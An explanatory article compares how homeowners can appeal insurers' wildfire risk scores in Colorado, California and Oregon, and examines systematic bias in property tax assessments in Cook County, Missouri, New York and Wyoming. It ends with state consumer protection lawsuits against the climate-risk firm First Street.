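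The law therefore calls for all three kinds of explanation, but leaves insurers room to be vague about improvements. In *UP Comments on Proposed Regs re Mitigation credits and discounts* (2026), a letter to the state's insurance commissioner, the consumer group United Policyholders asked for "will" in place of "may" where the draft rule described work that "may" lead to a discount. If clearing brush only "may" lower the premium, an owner with a contractor's quote still cannot tell whether the work is worth paying for.

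The state's model notice, in the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Bulletin No. B-5.56* (2026), is more useful. It has a row for each measure, with one column for the discount and another for the effect on the score. It also warns that a discount may apply only to the part of the premium that covers wildfire risk. If that part is $600 of a $3,000 premium, a 10 per cent discount saves $60, not $300. But insurers may write their own notices as long as they include what the statute requires.

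### Who may appeal in Colorado

The owner appeals to the insurer, which must acknowledge the appeal within 10 calendar days and give a written decision within 30. A late draft of the regulation, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *DRAFT Proposed New Regulation 5-1-XX*, gave owners at least 30 days to appeal and another 30 if their evidence was incomplete. Under the draft, the insurer would have to list the information it considered and explain a refusal in detail. It would apply a lower score from the start of the current policy but could not apply a higher one until the next renewal, so appealing would not risk an immediate increase. If the policy expired during the appeal, cover would continue for at least 10 days after the decision.

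The Colorado General Assembly narrowed the right to appeal while considering the bill. The bill as introduced would have allowed an appeal by any owner who "disagrees" with a score. The final text gives the right to an owner whose score, classification or discount "is inaccurate" and who provides evidence of mitigation.

The first condition is odd because the purpose of the appeal is to decide whether the score is inaccurate. Presumably the owner only has to allege that it is. The second condition excludes more people.

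| Owner's objection | Bill as introduced | Enacted law, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| The score ignores a certified fire-resistant roof | Can appeal | Can appeal |
| The insurer recorded a 30 per cent slope instead of 10 | Can appeal | Cannot appeal |
| The insurer scored the house next door by mistake | Can appeal | Cannot appeal |
| The model exaggerates the effect of slope on every home | Can appeal | Cannot appeal |

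An owner who had also cleared some brush could perhaps meet both conditions and challenge the incorrect slope in the same appeal. A neighbour with the same error but no brush to clear could not, and there is no obvious reason to treat them differently.

Read strictly, the law may also exclude some people who have done mitigation work, because it defines mitigation on a property as work demonstrated by a certification programme, such as the insurance industry's "Wildfire Prepared Home" designation. The draft regulation was less strict, requiring insurers to consider receipts, photographs and fire department inspections.

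The focus on mitigation reflects the complaint behind the law. Representative Brianna Titone, one of its sponsors, said that Coloradans had invested in mitigation "only to receive no discounts from their insurance companies", according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Law to Save Coloradans Money on Property Insurance Goes Into Effect* (2026). Requiring evidence also keeps out appeals from people who simply feel that their score is too high, but the legislature could have done this just as well by asking for evidence of any error, such as a surveyor's measurement of the slope.

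Insurers can allow broader appeals than the statute requires. Under the state's model notice, owners can appeal if they do not agree with "the information we currently have for your property", and Amica lets owners appeal if they think the score does not reflect their property or community. Both descriptions would cover an incorrect slope. But the bulletin that contains the model notice is not binding, and an insurer could cite the statute to refuse an appeal about the slope. The owner could then only ask for a correction as a favour or complain to the Division of Insurance.

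Even an owner with good evidence of mitigation may gain nothing. Amica invites owners to send photographs of cleared land and receipts for new roofs, but says on the same page that mitigation does not currently affect its premiums, scores or classifications, and that it offers no discounts. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires insurers to offer discounts if their models leave mitigation out. Amica may credit some work in another way, for instance by recording a new roof as a characteristic of the house.

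Colorado expects some insurers to count mitigation only when they decide whom to cover. The state added more model notices on April 6, according to AAIS's *Colorado Issues Amended Bulletin Regarding Certain Written Notices* (2026). ResourcePro's *Colorado Insurers Now Required to Give Annual Wildfire Risk and Mitigation Discount* describes one for use when mitigation may make a home eligible for cover without changing its score.

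Other amendments removed the requirement that the notice state the score's effect on the premium, and changed "specific" features of the property to "primary" ones. They also removed a guarantee that owners would get 60 days' notice of their score before renewal and 90 days' before nonrenewal. But they added the duty to give discounts and the right to appeal a discount, and extended the law to the FAIR Plan.

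### California's rule

California's rule, section 2644.9 of title 10 of the state's regulations, gives owners a broader right to appeal their home's wildfire score and a more specific explanation of it. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2022) includes the full text.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | Owner with an inaccurate score and evidence of mitigation | Anyone who disagrees with the score |
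| Reasons for the score | Primary features of the property | Detailed explanation that refers to specific features |
| Effect of the score on the premium | Not in the notice | In the notice |
| Notice before renewal | With the renewal offer | At least 45 days |
| Notice before nonrenewal | With the nonrenewal notice | At least 75 days |
| Uses of scores covered | Pricing, acceptance and nonrenewal | Pricing |

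The deadlines for answering an appeal are the same, 10 and 30 days. In California, the owner of the imaginary house could start an appeal by calling the insurer and saying the slope was wrong. The rule lists slope among the factors insurers may use. An insurer that requires an inspection to verify mitigation must offer a free one, according to the California Department of Insurance's *FAQ* (2025).

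Insurers must also state how much each improvement would save, in actual dollars instead of averages or ranges. The Department expects each measure to save the owner at least $1. The rule lists ten measures for a single property, from clearing under decks to enclosing the eaves, so under this minimum an owner who did all ten could count on saving only $10. The rule separately requires prices to reflect the reduced risk, and insurers would often find it hard to defend such a small discount. Still, a clear explanation can show an owner that the work would save little money.

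The weakness of California's final rule is that its notice and appeal requirements apply only to scores that affect the price. In comments on an earlier draft, Consumer Watchdog (2021) and other groups asked the state to apply them to scores that insurers use to decide whom to cover. An insurer with one score for pricing and another for refusing customers would have to explain only the first, though the second may matter far more to the owner. Colorado's law covers both kinds of score.

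The rule's text requires more public access to models than the state does in practice. Under the text, the public may inspect any wildfire model filed with the Department, even if its developer claims trade secret protection. But the FAQ says insurers need to publish only enough data and documentation to review the discounts, not the model itself. Colorado's statute treats filed models as trade secrets from the start.

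### Oregon's explanation on request

In 2025, Oregon repealed its wildfire map and passed House Bill 2563, which requires insurers to explain price increases to policyholders who ask in writing. The explanation must be in language "understandable to an average policyholder", according to the statute text published by Counsel Stack. The law covers car and home insurance renewals from September 1, 2026. In a presentation on the bill, the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation said that complaints had shown the need for it and that Oregon law did not usually require insurers to give individual reasons.

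The rules require an insurer to name between one and four factors behind an increase, each accounting for more than 2 per cent of the current premium, according to Insurance Business' *Oregon rolls out rate hike explanation rules, housing premium subsidy*. Suppose a $2,000 premium rises by $300, of which $160 comes from higher rebuilding costs, $90 from a new wildfire score, $35 from the owner's age group and $15 from fees. The threshold is $40, so the insurer names the rebuilding costs and the wildfire score.

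This explanation is easy to use because it is short and starts from a price increase the owner has noticed. It also shows the owner whether wildfire is the main cause. But it explains only the increase. If the insurer has had the wrong slope on file for ten years, the error keeps the premium too high without making it rise from one year to the next, so the explanation will never mention it. The law covers only renewals, so it doesn't help new applicants or owners whom the insurer refuses to renew.

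### The insurer as judge of its own score

In Colorado and California, the company that assigned the score decides the appeal, and neither state has an equivalent of a property tax appeal board for wildfire scores.

Letting the insurer decide first has practical advantages. The insurer has the data, can rerun the model, and can settle most factual errors with a photograph. The owner needs no lawyer and gets an answer within a month, whereas Johnston's tax appeal in Wyoming took two and a half years. Hiring an outside reviewer for several hundred dollars would make no sense in a dispute over a $110 discount. The insurer also has some reason to correct a score that is too high, because the owner of a low-risk house might otherwise switch to a competitor.

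That incentive is weak where few companies are willing to sell insurance, and high wildfire scores are common in those places. An insurer that rejects a valid appeal keeps the extra premium, and its staff may not know how an outside supplier's model works. Denials aren't automatically reviewed either, because insurers in both states send them to the regulator only if it asks. California requires insurers to tell owners who lose an appeal that they can contact the Department of Insurance. Amica gives its Colorado customers similar information but warns that the state's regulator "doesn't assign wildfire risk scores".

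Neither state appears to publish how many owners have appealed, how many won, or whether any insurer has been penalised. Colorado's law had been in force for five months by early December 2026. The state's regulator may also be slow to notice a problem, because the statute does not require insurers to send it denied appeals unless it asks, or to report how many appeals they receive. When the bill was introduced, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25-1182* (2025) forecast minimal added work for the state, including work from complaints.

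Before the law, the regulator could help owners recover missed discounts. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Annual Complaint and Recoveries Report* for the year to June 2025 describes an owner who installed a hail-resistant roof and gave the agent the receipt, but never got the discount. After the Division stepped in, the company confirmed that the agent had sent it the paperwork in 2020, and refunded $2,251.58 plus interest.

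In Colorado, health insurance decisions can also go to an independent reviewer. The same report describes a student who had a stroke and whose insurer refused to pay for care it called medically unnecessary. The insurer upheld its decision on appeal, but an independent reviewer overturned it, which recovered $104,292. A regulator naturally chooses success stories for its annual report, so these two cases do not show how often insurers get appeals wrong. But the student's case does show that an independent reviewer can correct a mistake that the insurer's own appeal process missed.

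A similar review of wildfire scores could be limited to nonrenewals, where the owner could lose the policy and not just a discount. The reviewer would not need access to the secret model. For example, an engineer could determine that the ground slopes at 10 per cent, and the insurer would then have to rerun the score with that figure. The regulator would still handle errors in the model itself.

### What regulators ask about filed scores

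From January 1, 2027, Colorado's Regulation 5-1-29 will set out how insurers must document and justify their wildfire models in rate filings and explain how they use the models to accept or refuse customers (Sugrim, 2026). A regulator dissatisfied with a filing can send an objection, a formal letter the insurer must answer before getting approval.

The most widely reported figure on objections comes from ZestyAI, a company that sells property risk models to insurers and software for researching rate filings. In *How Long Does It Take to Get a P&C Rate Filing Approved?* (2026), the company counted 20,183 approved rate filings for home, car and commercial property insurance from all 50 states and Washington, D.C., in the year to May 8, 2026. Of these, 8,776, or 44 per cent, had drawn at least one objection. The share was 53 per cent for homeowners' insurance and 100 per cent for homeowners'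 filings in California.

ZestyAI did not separate filings that used machine-learning scores from the rest, so the figure does not measure doubts about those scores. Many objections were about paperwork, such as a missing checklist in Michigan. The count also leaves out filings that insurers withdrew, some of which may have drawn the most serious objections. If insurers made 100 filings and withdrew 20 after objections, and 35 of the 80 approved filings also drew objections, the objection rate would be 44 per cent among approved filings but 55 per cent among all filings.

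ZestyAI argues that regulators' objections hurt customers. Bryan Rehor, its director of regulatory affairs, told Insurance Journal (*Regulator Objections Quantified*, 2026) that a justified increase of 9 per cent can grow to 15 per cent if approval stalls for a year. This could happen when costs are rising and the original request was sound. But if the regulator finds that only 5 per cent was justified, the delay has saved customers money. ZestyAI's published findings do not show how often objections changed the price. The company puts the median delay at 38 days, though complicated filings would probably take longer even without an objection.

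ZestyAI found that regulators' objections varied by state and type of insurance. For homeowners' insurance, regulators in California, Iowa and Nebraska looked closely at how insurers had built their pricing formulas, while those in states exposed to hurricanes often asked for documents on catastrophe models. For car insurance, regulators in more than 20 states most often asked for support for the factors that set the price. ZestyAI advises insurers to include tests on data held back when fitting the model. In an item on Colorado's bill, the magazine Actuarial Review similarly told actuaries that "explainability is key for ease of filing".

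ZestyAI (2026) reported that a Washington regulator warned insurers against words such as "above average" and "better" in their pricing manuals, because any two people who apply the manual to the same risk must reach the same premium. Under that test, an insurer could not give a discount for a roof "in better condition", but it could give one for a roof that a named version of a model grades 4 or 5. The grade can still be wrong. If the model classifies a shadow as damage and grades a sound roof 2, anyone who applies the manual will refuse the discount.

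Vendors advertise regulators' acceptance of their models. In August 2026 ZestyAI (2026) announced that regulators in more than 20 states had accepted its Z-WATER model for use in insurers' filings. The model scores homes for water damage not caused by weather. Acceptance lets an insurer use the model to set prices, but the regulator does not check the facts recorded for each home.

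## Systematic errors that individual appeals do not correct

An appeal over a tax valuation or a wildfire score changes the figure for one property. That can correct an input error, but it does little about systematic error, which makes figures consistently too high or too low for a recognisable group of properties. The best evidence on this comes from property tax, because researchers can compare official values with sale prices.

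Suppose a town has ten homes worth $200,000 and ten worth $600,000. Its model values all the cheap homes 15 per cent too high and all the expensive ones 15 per cent too low. A second town has the same homes and errors of the same size, but the errors are random, with half the homes in each group valued too high and half too low. Each town needs to raise $80,000 in property tax.

| | Biased town | Town with random errors |
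|---|---|---|
| Median ratio of value to price | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coefficient of dispersion (scatter) | 15 | 15 |
| Price-related differential | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Average tax on a $200,000 home | $2,486 | $2,000 |
| Average tax on a $600,000 home | $5,514 | $6,000 |

The towns look identical on the first two measures, and both would pass the usual tests for an older neighbourhood. But in the biased town, every owner of a cheap home overpays by $486 a year, and every owner of an expensive one underpays by the same amount. Economists call such assessments regressive, because the tax takes a larger share of a cheap home's value than of an expensive one's.

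### How appeals can widen the gap

In the biased town, a 10 per cent cut in assessed value saves the owner of an expensive home about $551 a year and the owner of a cheap one about $249. Owners of expensive homes, who already benefit from the model's bias, therefore have more reason to appeal.

Suppose five owners of expensive homes win a 10 per cent cut in their assessments by pointing to similar homes with lower values, while one owner of a cheap home gets an assessment corrected to $200,000. The town still needs $80,000, so it raises the tax rate. The other nine owners of cheap homes now pay $2,586 each, $100 more than before the appeals.

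Appeals can make a tax roll more regressive even if every decision is right. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* that appeals mostly lower the valuations of expensive homes that the assessor had overvalued. Each correction makes the roll more accurate, but it also lowers the average valuation of expensive homes relative to their prices, while overvalued cheap homes stay as they were.

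### National studies

Christopher Berry, a public policy professor at the University of Chicago, compared assessed values with prices in millions of home sales across 2,600 counties from 2007 to 2017. In *Reassessing the Property Tax* (2021), he found that within a jurisdiction, assessors valued the cheapest tenth of homes at, on average, twice as high a percentage of their sale price as the most expensive tenth.

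Smith and colleagues used newer data on 26 million sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2023, in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. In 98 per cent of those counties, more expensive homes tended to be assessed at a lower share of their sale price.

According to Smith and colleagues, the economists Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard estimated in *The Assessment Gap* (2022) that Black and Hispanic residents pay 10 to 13 per cent more property tax for the same public services, after allowing for the taxing jurisdiction, income and the property's characteristics. Part of the gap arose within neighbourhoods, through appeals. *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025), from the Cook County Treasurer's Office, quotes the economists' finding that Black and Hispanic owners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and got smaller reductions when they won.

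This pattern can arise even when an assessor favours nobody. Suppose two houses have the same floor area and age, but one has a new kitchen and sells for $350,000, while the other has damp walls and sells for $250,000. An assessor who cannot see the interiors values both at $300,000. The house with damp walls is then assessed at 120 per cent of its sale price, and the one with the new kitchen at 86 per cent. Berry attributes most regressivity to such limits in assessors' data and methods.

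### Can sale prices prove the bias?

The same ratios could arise even if the assessor made no error. Suppose the two houses are identical and each is worth $300,000, but one seller was in a hurry and accepted $250,000, while the other found an eager buyer at $350,000. The assessor correctly valued both at $300,000, yet the ratios are again 120 and 86 per cent. A study that treats each sale price as the true value would wrongly find the assessments regressive.

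Berry concluded that such errors in sale prices could not explain the national result, but *Why Are Residential Property Tax Rates Regressive?* (Amornsiripanitch, 2022) attributed a large part of it to them, using a statistical technique that uses one measure to separate out the noise in another. It attributed 60 per cent of the remaining regressivity to valuation methods that ignore differences between houses and neighbourhoods, and 40 per cent to infrequent reappraisal.

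The two studies therefore differ on the size of the problem, but both find that assessors' methods cause some of it. For a single pair of houses, a later sale would help to identify the cause. If the $250,000 house sells cheaply again, it probably has a defect that the model doesn't account for.

Homes that sell may also differ from homes that do not, although Smith and colleagues found no significant differences in the characteristics they checked. The commercial data used in national studies can show a different level of regressivity from a county's own records. Sale prices may reflect prejudice. If buyers pay less for a house because it is in a mostly Black neighbourhood, the price is a poor guide to what the house ought to be worth. Price is still the legal standard, however, and an owner who can sell for only $250,000 has good reason to object to being taxed on $300,000.

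Better data can reduce the bias, though not everywhere. Smith and colleagues built two test models for each of 2,059 counties, one with three facts about each property and one with as many as the data allowed. The extra facts significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and improved both in 907 of them. In the other 1,151 counties, at least one measure did not change significantly. The researchers also added census information about neighbourhoods, such as income and education, to existing valuations. This improved both measures in 229 of 1,619 counties, and improved one but worsened the other in nine.

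Few offices are set up to do this. In a 2019 IAAO survey, 16 per cent of offices used regression-based models, and a quarter of respondents said the results of such models were difficult to explain to taxpayers.

### Cook County's old system

The Chicago Tribune and University of Chicago researchers examined appeals on more than 2.7 million residential parcels in Cook County, Illinois. Their main finding, reproduced in Capitol Fax (2017), was that standard measures of fairness got worse after appeals in every year from 2009 to 2015. Even after appeals, owners of the cheapest quarter of homes paid nearly $500 a year more than they would have under a fair system.

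The county board's president and the assessor, Joseph Berrios, asked for an outside review. Civic Consulting Alliance's *Summary of Analytical Findings* (2018) confirmed that residential values were more scattered and more regressive than industry standards allow. It also found that homes appeared to meet the legal requirement of assessment at 10 per cent of market value. Like the biased town, the county could have an acceptable overall assessment level and still overtax people with cheap homes. Berry estimated that $2.2 billion of tax was shifted from undertaxed to overtaxed properties in Chicago from 2011 to 2015, according to an abstract published by Capitol Fax (2018).

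Two neighbourhood groups sued Berrios in December 2017, alleging that the assessments discriminated against Black and Hispanic owners. Business owners brought a separate federal case, *A.F. Moore & Associates v. Pappas*, claiming that the county assessed them at a higher percentage of market value than their peers. Federal courts normally stay out of state tax disputes, but in 2020 an appeal court let this one proceed because Illinois's procedure gave the owners no way to raise their constitutional claim. Under that procedure, owners could argue that a value was wrong but could not challenge the county's method.

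The political challenge worked faster. Berrios lost the 2018 primary election to Fritz Kaegi, whose office brought in data scientists, adopted the machine-learning model described earlier and published its code.

### What changed under the new model

Berry evaluated the results in September 2025, using public data. According to The Daily Line's *U. of C. study finds Kaegi made property assessments fairer* (2025), the old office in its last years valued the cheapest 5 per cent of homes, excluding condominiums, at 125 per cent of their prices and the most expensive 5 per cent at 82 per cent. Under Kaegi, all groups of homes were within 10 per cent of their correct share of the tax. The Cook County Assessor's Office emphasised in *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi’s Reforms* (2025) that owners of the cheaper 70 per cent of homes had paid $1.9 billion less than they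 would have under the old system.

Valuations became less accurate on another measure, with the median home's valuation falling from 88 per cent of its sale price under Berrios to 86 per cent in Kaegi's first term and 82 per cent in his second. The Real Deal's *Kaegi credited with fixes to unfair tax system, but accuracy lags* (2025) described the system as fairer but possibly less accurate. Berry suggested two causes: the reductions Kaegi made early in the pandemic and the delay between sales and assessments.

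If the office values every home at 82 per cent of its price, the tax rate rises and each homeowner's share of the residential tax stays the same. But this uniform shortfall favours homeowners over businesses if the office values businesses at their full price.

The evaluation shows that a county can largely remove a bias of this size within a few years, which hundreds of thousands of appeals had failed to do. The machine-learning program may not be the only cause of the improvement, because the new office changed its staff, data and procedures at the same time.

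Publishing the code made less difference to individual owners. In *Does Location Really Matter?*, the Cook County Assessor's Office acknowledges that using the code and its documentation requires advanced knowledge of machine learning and programming. The office has since built an online report that shows owners how recent sales affected their assessment.

### Who appeals in Cook County now

The county treasurer's study covered more than two million appeals made from 2021 to 2023 to the assessor or the Board of Review, a separately elected body that can change the assessor's values. Over those three years, owners in the lowest-income neighbourhoods appealed about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in the highest-income ones. In Chicago's 2021 reassessment, the rate was 3.4 per cent in West Englewood, a mostly poor and Black area, and more than 96 per cent in the wealthier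 Loop downtown.

Appeals raised tax bills by nearly 10 per cent in neighbourhoods with a median household income below $50,000, and by 5 per cent where it was $150,000 or more. Appeal rates differed between white neighbourhoods and Black or Latino ones even when their incomes were similar.

Some of the difference may reflect better valuations. The treasurer's office notes that the 2021 reassessment lowered the initial values of many homes in poorer parts of Chicago, so their owners had less reason to appeal. It is impossible to tell from an appeal rate alone whether people did not appeal because they were satisfied, did not know they could, or expected to lose.

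Appeals mostly shifted taxes from businesses to homeowners. They cut business taxes by about $3.3 billion over the three years and added $1.9 billion to homeowners' bills. In Chicago's 2024 reassessment, the Board of Review reduced commercial values by 17 per cent and residential values by 1 per cent, according to the Cook County Assessor's Office (2025).

Kaegi blamed the Board for undoing the reforms. The Cook County Board of Review (2026) calls itself "a critical check" on the assessor, and some evidence supports this. A consultant's report for the county, summarised in the treasurer's study, found that the assessor had overvalued Chicago's businesses as a group in 2021. The Board's reductions brought them to about the right level overall but left the most valuable business properties undervalued. In the northern suburbs, the report found that both offices undervalued businesses. Homeowners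 should therefore have been paying part of the $1.9 billion, though the correct amount is unknown.

The two offices have begun to reconcile how they value property. In the 2025 reassessment of the northern suburbs, appeals shifted less of the tax burden to homes than in earlier years, perhaps because the offices agreed more often about commercial values, according to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment* (2026). Yi announced in *Cook County Property Tax Reform Group Announces New, Unified Method* that the offices would use a joint method for the 2026 tax year.

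In March 2026 Kaegi lost the Democratic primary to Pat Hynes, a suburban assessor who had once worked in his office and who accused him of introducing new errors. Median tax bills had just risen by an average of 30 per cent in 15 neighbourhoods on Chicago's West and South Sides, according to WTTW News' *Two-Term Incumbent Fritz Kaegi Concedes to Pat Hynes*. The treasurer's office blamed falling property values downtown. Although the tax was divided more fairly among homes, people were still angry at Kaegi about the size of their bills. Hynes won the November election, according to WTTW News' *Pat Hynes on Winning Cook County Assessor Race, Easing Tax Burdens* (2026).

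### Missouri's order to roll back a county's values

A Missouri state agency tried to correct a whole county's assessments. Jackson County, which includes most of Kansas City, raised many valuations sharply in 2023. State law requires a physical inspection before an assessor raises a home's value by 15 per cent or more, and the owner can ask for an inspection of the interior.

In August 2024 the State Tax Commission found that the county had failed to carry out inspections properly or tell owners about their rights. It ordered the county to roll back the affected increases (KSHB 41, *Missouri State Tax Commission orders rollback*). The rollback excluded new construction and improvements.

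The county refused to follow the order, which officials called "unconstitutional" and "unprecedented" (Kite, 2024). That November, a judge dismissed the state's lawsuit to enforce it, according to KCUR's *Missouri sued to roll back Jackson County's property value hikes* (2024). But the county had also sued to overturn the order, and it lost that case on March 31, 2025.

The court found that the county's June 2023 notices misstated the law and left owners too little time to request an inspection or appeal, as quoted in a later decision by the Missouri State Tax Commission (2025). The argument that owners should have appealed bad valuations was therefore unconvincing. Courts usually defer to assessors, but here the court deferred to the Commission, which had overruled one. It considered only whether the Commission had substantial evidence of the errors and had acted reasonably, not what the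 houses were worth, and held that the Commission had met both tests, according to another Commission decision.

Three weeks later, the Commission issued a second order, for the 2025 reassessment. KSHB 41 reported that the order required the county to use the lower of two possible values for certain properties.

The 15 per cent limit is a crude correction because it depends on a home's old valuation, not its market value. Suppose two identical houses are each worth $300,000, and the county had valued one at $200,000 and the other at $280,000. The limit holds the first at $230,000, but the second can rise to $300,000, an increase of only 7 per cent. Its owner then pays 30 per cent more tax than the neighbour. The limit gives the most relief to owners whose homes the county had undervalued most, and some of them had been paying too little for years.

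Owners still needed individual appeals when a property had problems that a countywide percentage could not account for, such as shallow water at its dock. The county had first valued one lakefront home at $796,820, then cut this to $690,000 to comply with the order. The owners' appraiser put it at $585,000, partly because they could not reach the lake from their dock in summer. The Commission set aside the county's figure, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Missouri Tax Commission Overturns Jackson County’s Property Valuation for Lakefront Home* (2026).

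People also waited a long time for the order to affect their assessments. In August 2026, three years after the disputed assessments, the Missouri State Tax Commission was still recording in individual cases that the county had complied with it.

### New York's shared ratio

The New York ruling of February 2026 on official assessment ratios concerned 21 homeowners on Long Island. In the earlier example, the official ratio was 10 per cent, but the town assessed homes at an average of 8 per cent of their value. An owner assessed at 10 per cent pays a quarter more than the average owner of an equally valuable home. But if the owner has to accept the official ratio, the assessment looks correct and the appeal fails. The error is in the official ratio, which applies to every home in the municipality.

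The appeal court let the homeowners challenge that number, reasoning that barring them would frustrate the purpose of a procedure meant to be "efficient, inexpensive, and simple", according to Bloomberg Tax's *New York Judges Revive Homeowners’ Property Tax Assessment Case* (2026). Twenty-one owners can share the cost of one ratio study, which makes the challenge more realistic than it would be for one owner.

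The ruling lets an owner use evidence about a whole group, but each small-claims case still covers only one home's assessment. If the owners prove that the ratio is 8 per cent, their neighbours do not automatically get a lower assessment. If most of the owners who commission these studies have expensive homes, successful challenges could make the town's assessments more regressive, as appeals did in Cook County.

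### Wyoming's refusal to certify

Wyoming's State Board of Equalization refused to certify residential values in June 2026 and blamed the 4 per cent cap rather than the appraisal model. Assessors still estimate each home's market value, but the cap, set by a 2024 law, limits yearly increases in the taxable value of many homes. When someone buys or enlarges a home, the cap no longer applies and the taxable value resets to the market level.

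Suppose two identical houses are each worth $400,000 and the market rises by 10 per cent a year for three years, so that each is worth $532,400. The long-standing owner of one is taxed on a value that has risen only to about $450,000. A neighbour who has just bought the other is taxed on the full $532,400, which is 18 per cent more. An appeal would not help the neighbour, because the assessor has valued the home accurately.

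About 60 per cent of Wyoming's homes had capped values, according to the Wyoming State Board of Equalization's *Answer to Complaint and Counterclaims* (2026). The Board had also found thousands of cases in each county in which a more valuable home had a lower taxable value than a less valuable one. It pointed out that an owner could add hundreds of thousands of dollars to a home's value by renovating the interior and still keep the cap, but would lose it by adding one square foot of floor. The statutory cap has much the same effect as sales chasing, which the Board normally tries to prevent.

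Governor Mark Gordon sued the Board, arguing that it had in effect struck down a statute, which only a court can do. The Board replied that it had never declared the law unconstitutional and had only refused to certify values that did not meet the constitution's uniformity requirement. Without certification, local governments might have been unable to collect residential property taxes for schools, roads and police.

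Judge Nathaniel Hibben ordered the Board to certify the values while the case continued. "The board might be right or not," he said, as quoted by WyoFile. The Board then asked the court to strike down the cap. According to Mullen (2026), in *Equalization Board agrees to apply tax cap while legal battle unfolds*, the two sides agreed in early July to keep the cap in force until the court decides, and the Board may record its objections in its certifications. The losing side was expected to appeal to the Wyoming Supreme Court, according to the same report.

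The judge's order was a sensible temporary measure, because a missed tax collection would have harmed everyone who relies on local services, including the owners who were paying too much. But the gap between capped and uncapped homes can grow each year that the market rises faster than 4 per cent, so a long case makes the correction more painful.

### Who pays for a correction

Correcting a whole roll raises some tax bills. In the biased town, accurate values would cut the tax on each cheap home by $486, or about 20 per cent, and raise it on each expensive home by the same amount, or about 9 per cent. The owners of the expensive homes did nothing wrong, and some may have stretched their budgets to buy, based on the old tax bill. That is a good reason to warn them and perhaps to phase in the increase, but a weaker reason to leave the values alone, since the owners of the ten cheap homes have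 been paying the difference.

Refunds for past years are harder to justify because the town has already spent the money. Officials in the Jackson County area feared budget shortfalls after the rollback order, according to KCUR's *Missouri orders Jackson County property tax rollback, sparking fears of budget shortfalls* (2024). Feist reported in *Judge rules against Jackson County in property tax suit* that the county argued undoing the 2023 assessments would have "significant and unequal consequences".

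Illinois lets many local taxing bodies recover the cost of refunds through later tax bills, which added $136 million to Cook County's property taxes in 2023. If the town with biased assessments refunded one year's overpayment this way, it would owe the ten owners of cheap homes $4,865 and add that sum to the next year's tax. With accurate values, those owners would pay a quarter of the added tax, so each would receive about $486 and then pay back about $122.

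Deadlines for appeals exist partly so that schools and cities can plan around a settled tax roll. They are fair when an owner can discover the error in time. The owner of a $200,000 home may suspect that an assessment of $230,000 is too high, but cannot tell from one notice that the model has overvalued every cheap home in town. Discovering that may take a study of several years' sales, published long after the deadline.

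The case for reopening past years is strongest where officials kept owners from appealing, as Jackson County did with late and misleading notices. Where a model built in good faith turns out to be biased, it makes more sense to correct the next roll promptly for everyone, whether or not they appealed, and leave the old ones closed. Owners would stop overpaying, although they would not recover past overpayments, and the town would not have to tax the same people to fund refunds.

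## Published risk scores and disagreement between models

A published risk score is a private firm's estimate, not the result of an official decision. It is shown to home buyers or sold to lenders and other businesses. The best-known scores in the United States come from First Street, a climate-risk company that began as a non-profit. It rates homes from 1 to 10 for flood, wildfire, wind, heat and air quality, and property websites such as Redfin show the ratings beside the price and photographs.

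If a Colorado insurer used First Street's wildfire score to raise the premium on the imaginary timber house, the state's 2026 law would require the insurer to explain the score and allow an owner with evidence of mitigation to appeal. The 2026 law would not apply if a buyer saw the same score online and offered $20,000 less. The seller would have to rely on ordinary law about false statements and unfair trading. Florida and Nebraska are now testing how far those ordinary laws reach.

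### Opinion, fact or product

The law that applies depends on how a court classifies the score.

| What the court considers | Area of law | What the challenger generally has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The score as an opinion | Free speech | Usually no claim is possible |
| The score as a statement of fact | Defamation or disparagement | The statement was false and the publisher was at fault |
| The score as a product | Product liability | A defect caused a kind of harm that this law covers |
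| The firm's claims about the score | Consumer protection | The claims tended to mislead people |

A New York appeals court held in 2024 that an online review calling a law firm's lawyers "rude" was pure opinion and not defamatory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Evades NY Law Firm's Push to Identify User Behind Review* (2024). But in a case published on FindLaw, the court let claims for defamation and product disparagement proceed because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the defendant knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were.

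A flood score falls somewhere between the two. Nobody can observe a 1 per cent chance of flooding by inspecting a house, but the estimate depends on facts a surveyor can check, such as the height of the ground.

Treating a risk score as a product is a less promising legal theory. In July 2025 a New York appeal court voted 3–2 to dismiss Meta, Google and Reddit from a lawsuit over a mass shooting, avoiding a ruling that algorithms are products, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court Avoids 'Can of Worms' With Algorithm Liability Decision* (2025). Even if a score were a product, product liability law in most states does not cover purely financial losses such as a lower sale price.

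Consumer protection law lets a state avoid much of this argument by challenging what the firm says about its scores. "Independent scientists have reviewed our model" is a factual claim that anyone with the dates and documents can check, unlike a forecast that a home has a 74 per cent chance of flooding in 30 years.

### The Florida and Nebraska lawsuits

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued First Street in state court on October 23, 2026, under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. He alleges that the company's home risk scores are misleading and based on "faulty risk factors", and that they made Florida homes sell more slowly and for less (Johnson, 2026, *Florida AG sues climate analytics provider First Street over home risk scores*). He also accused the company of "climate chicanery" and of profiting from information about "fake" risks (Claims Journal, 2026,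 *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores*). Florida argues that errors in the scores could also affect insurance, because insurers use the company's data.

The accusation of activism adds little, since a firm's motives do not make its flood estimates wrong.

Nebraska had filed a similar suit on August 27. Attorney General Michael Hilgers's *State of Nebraska v. First Street Technology, Inc* (2026) makes 26 claims under two consumer protection statutes. Hilgers alleges that First Street persuaded buyers to rely on its scores without telling them about the models' limits. He accepts that every model contains errors and does not ask for perfect accuracy.

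The best-supported allegation concerns peer review. In February 2023, First Street's engineering partner, Arup, described their wind model as peer-reviewed, and First Street did the same in July. The authors did not submit the paper on the model to a journal until August 14, and the journal published it in November. First Street's chief data officer had acknowledged that the model was still awaiting review and said the underlying technique dated from a 2006 publication.

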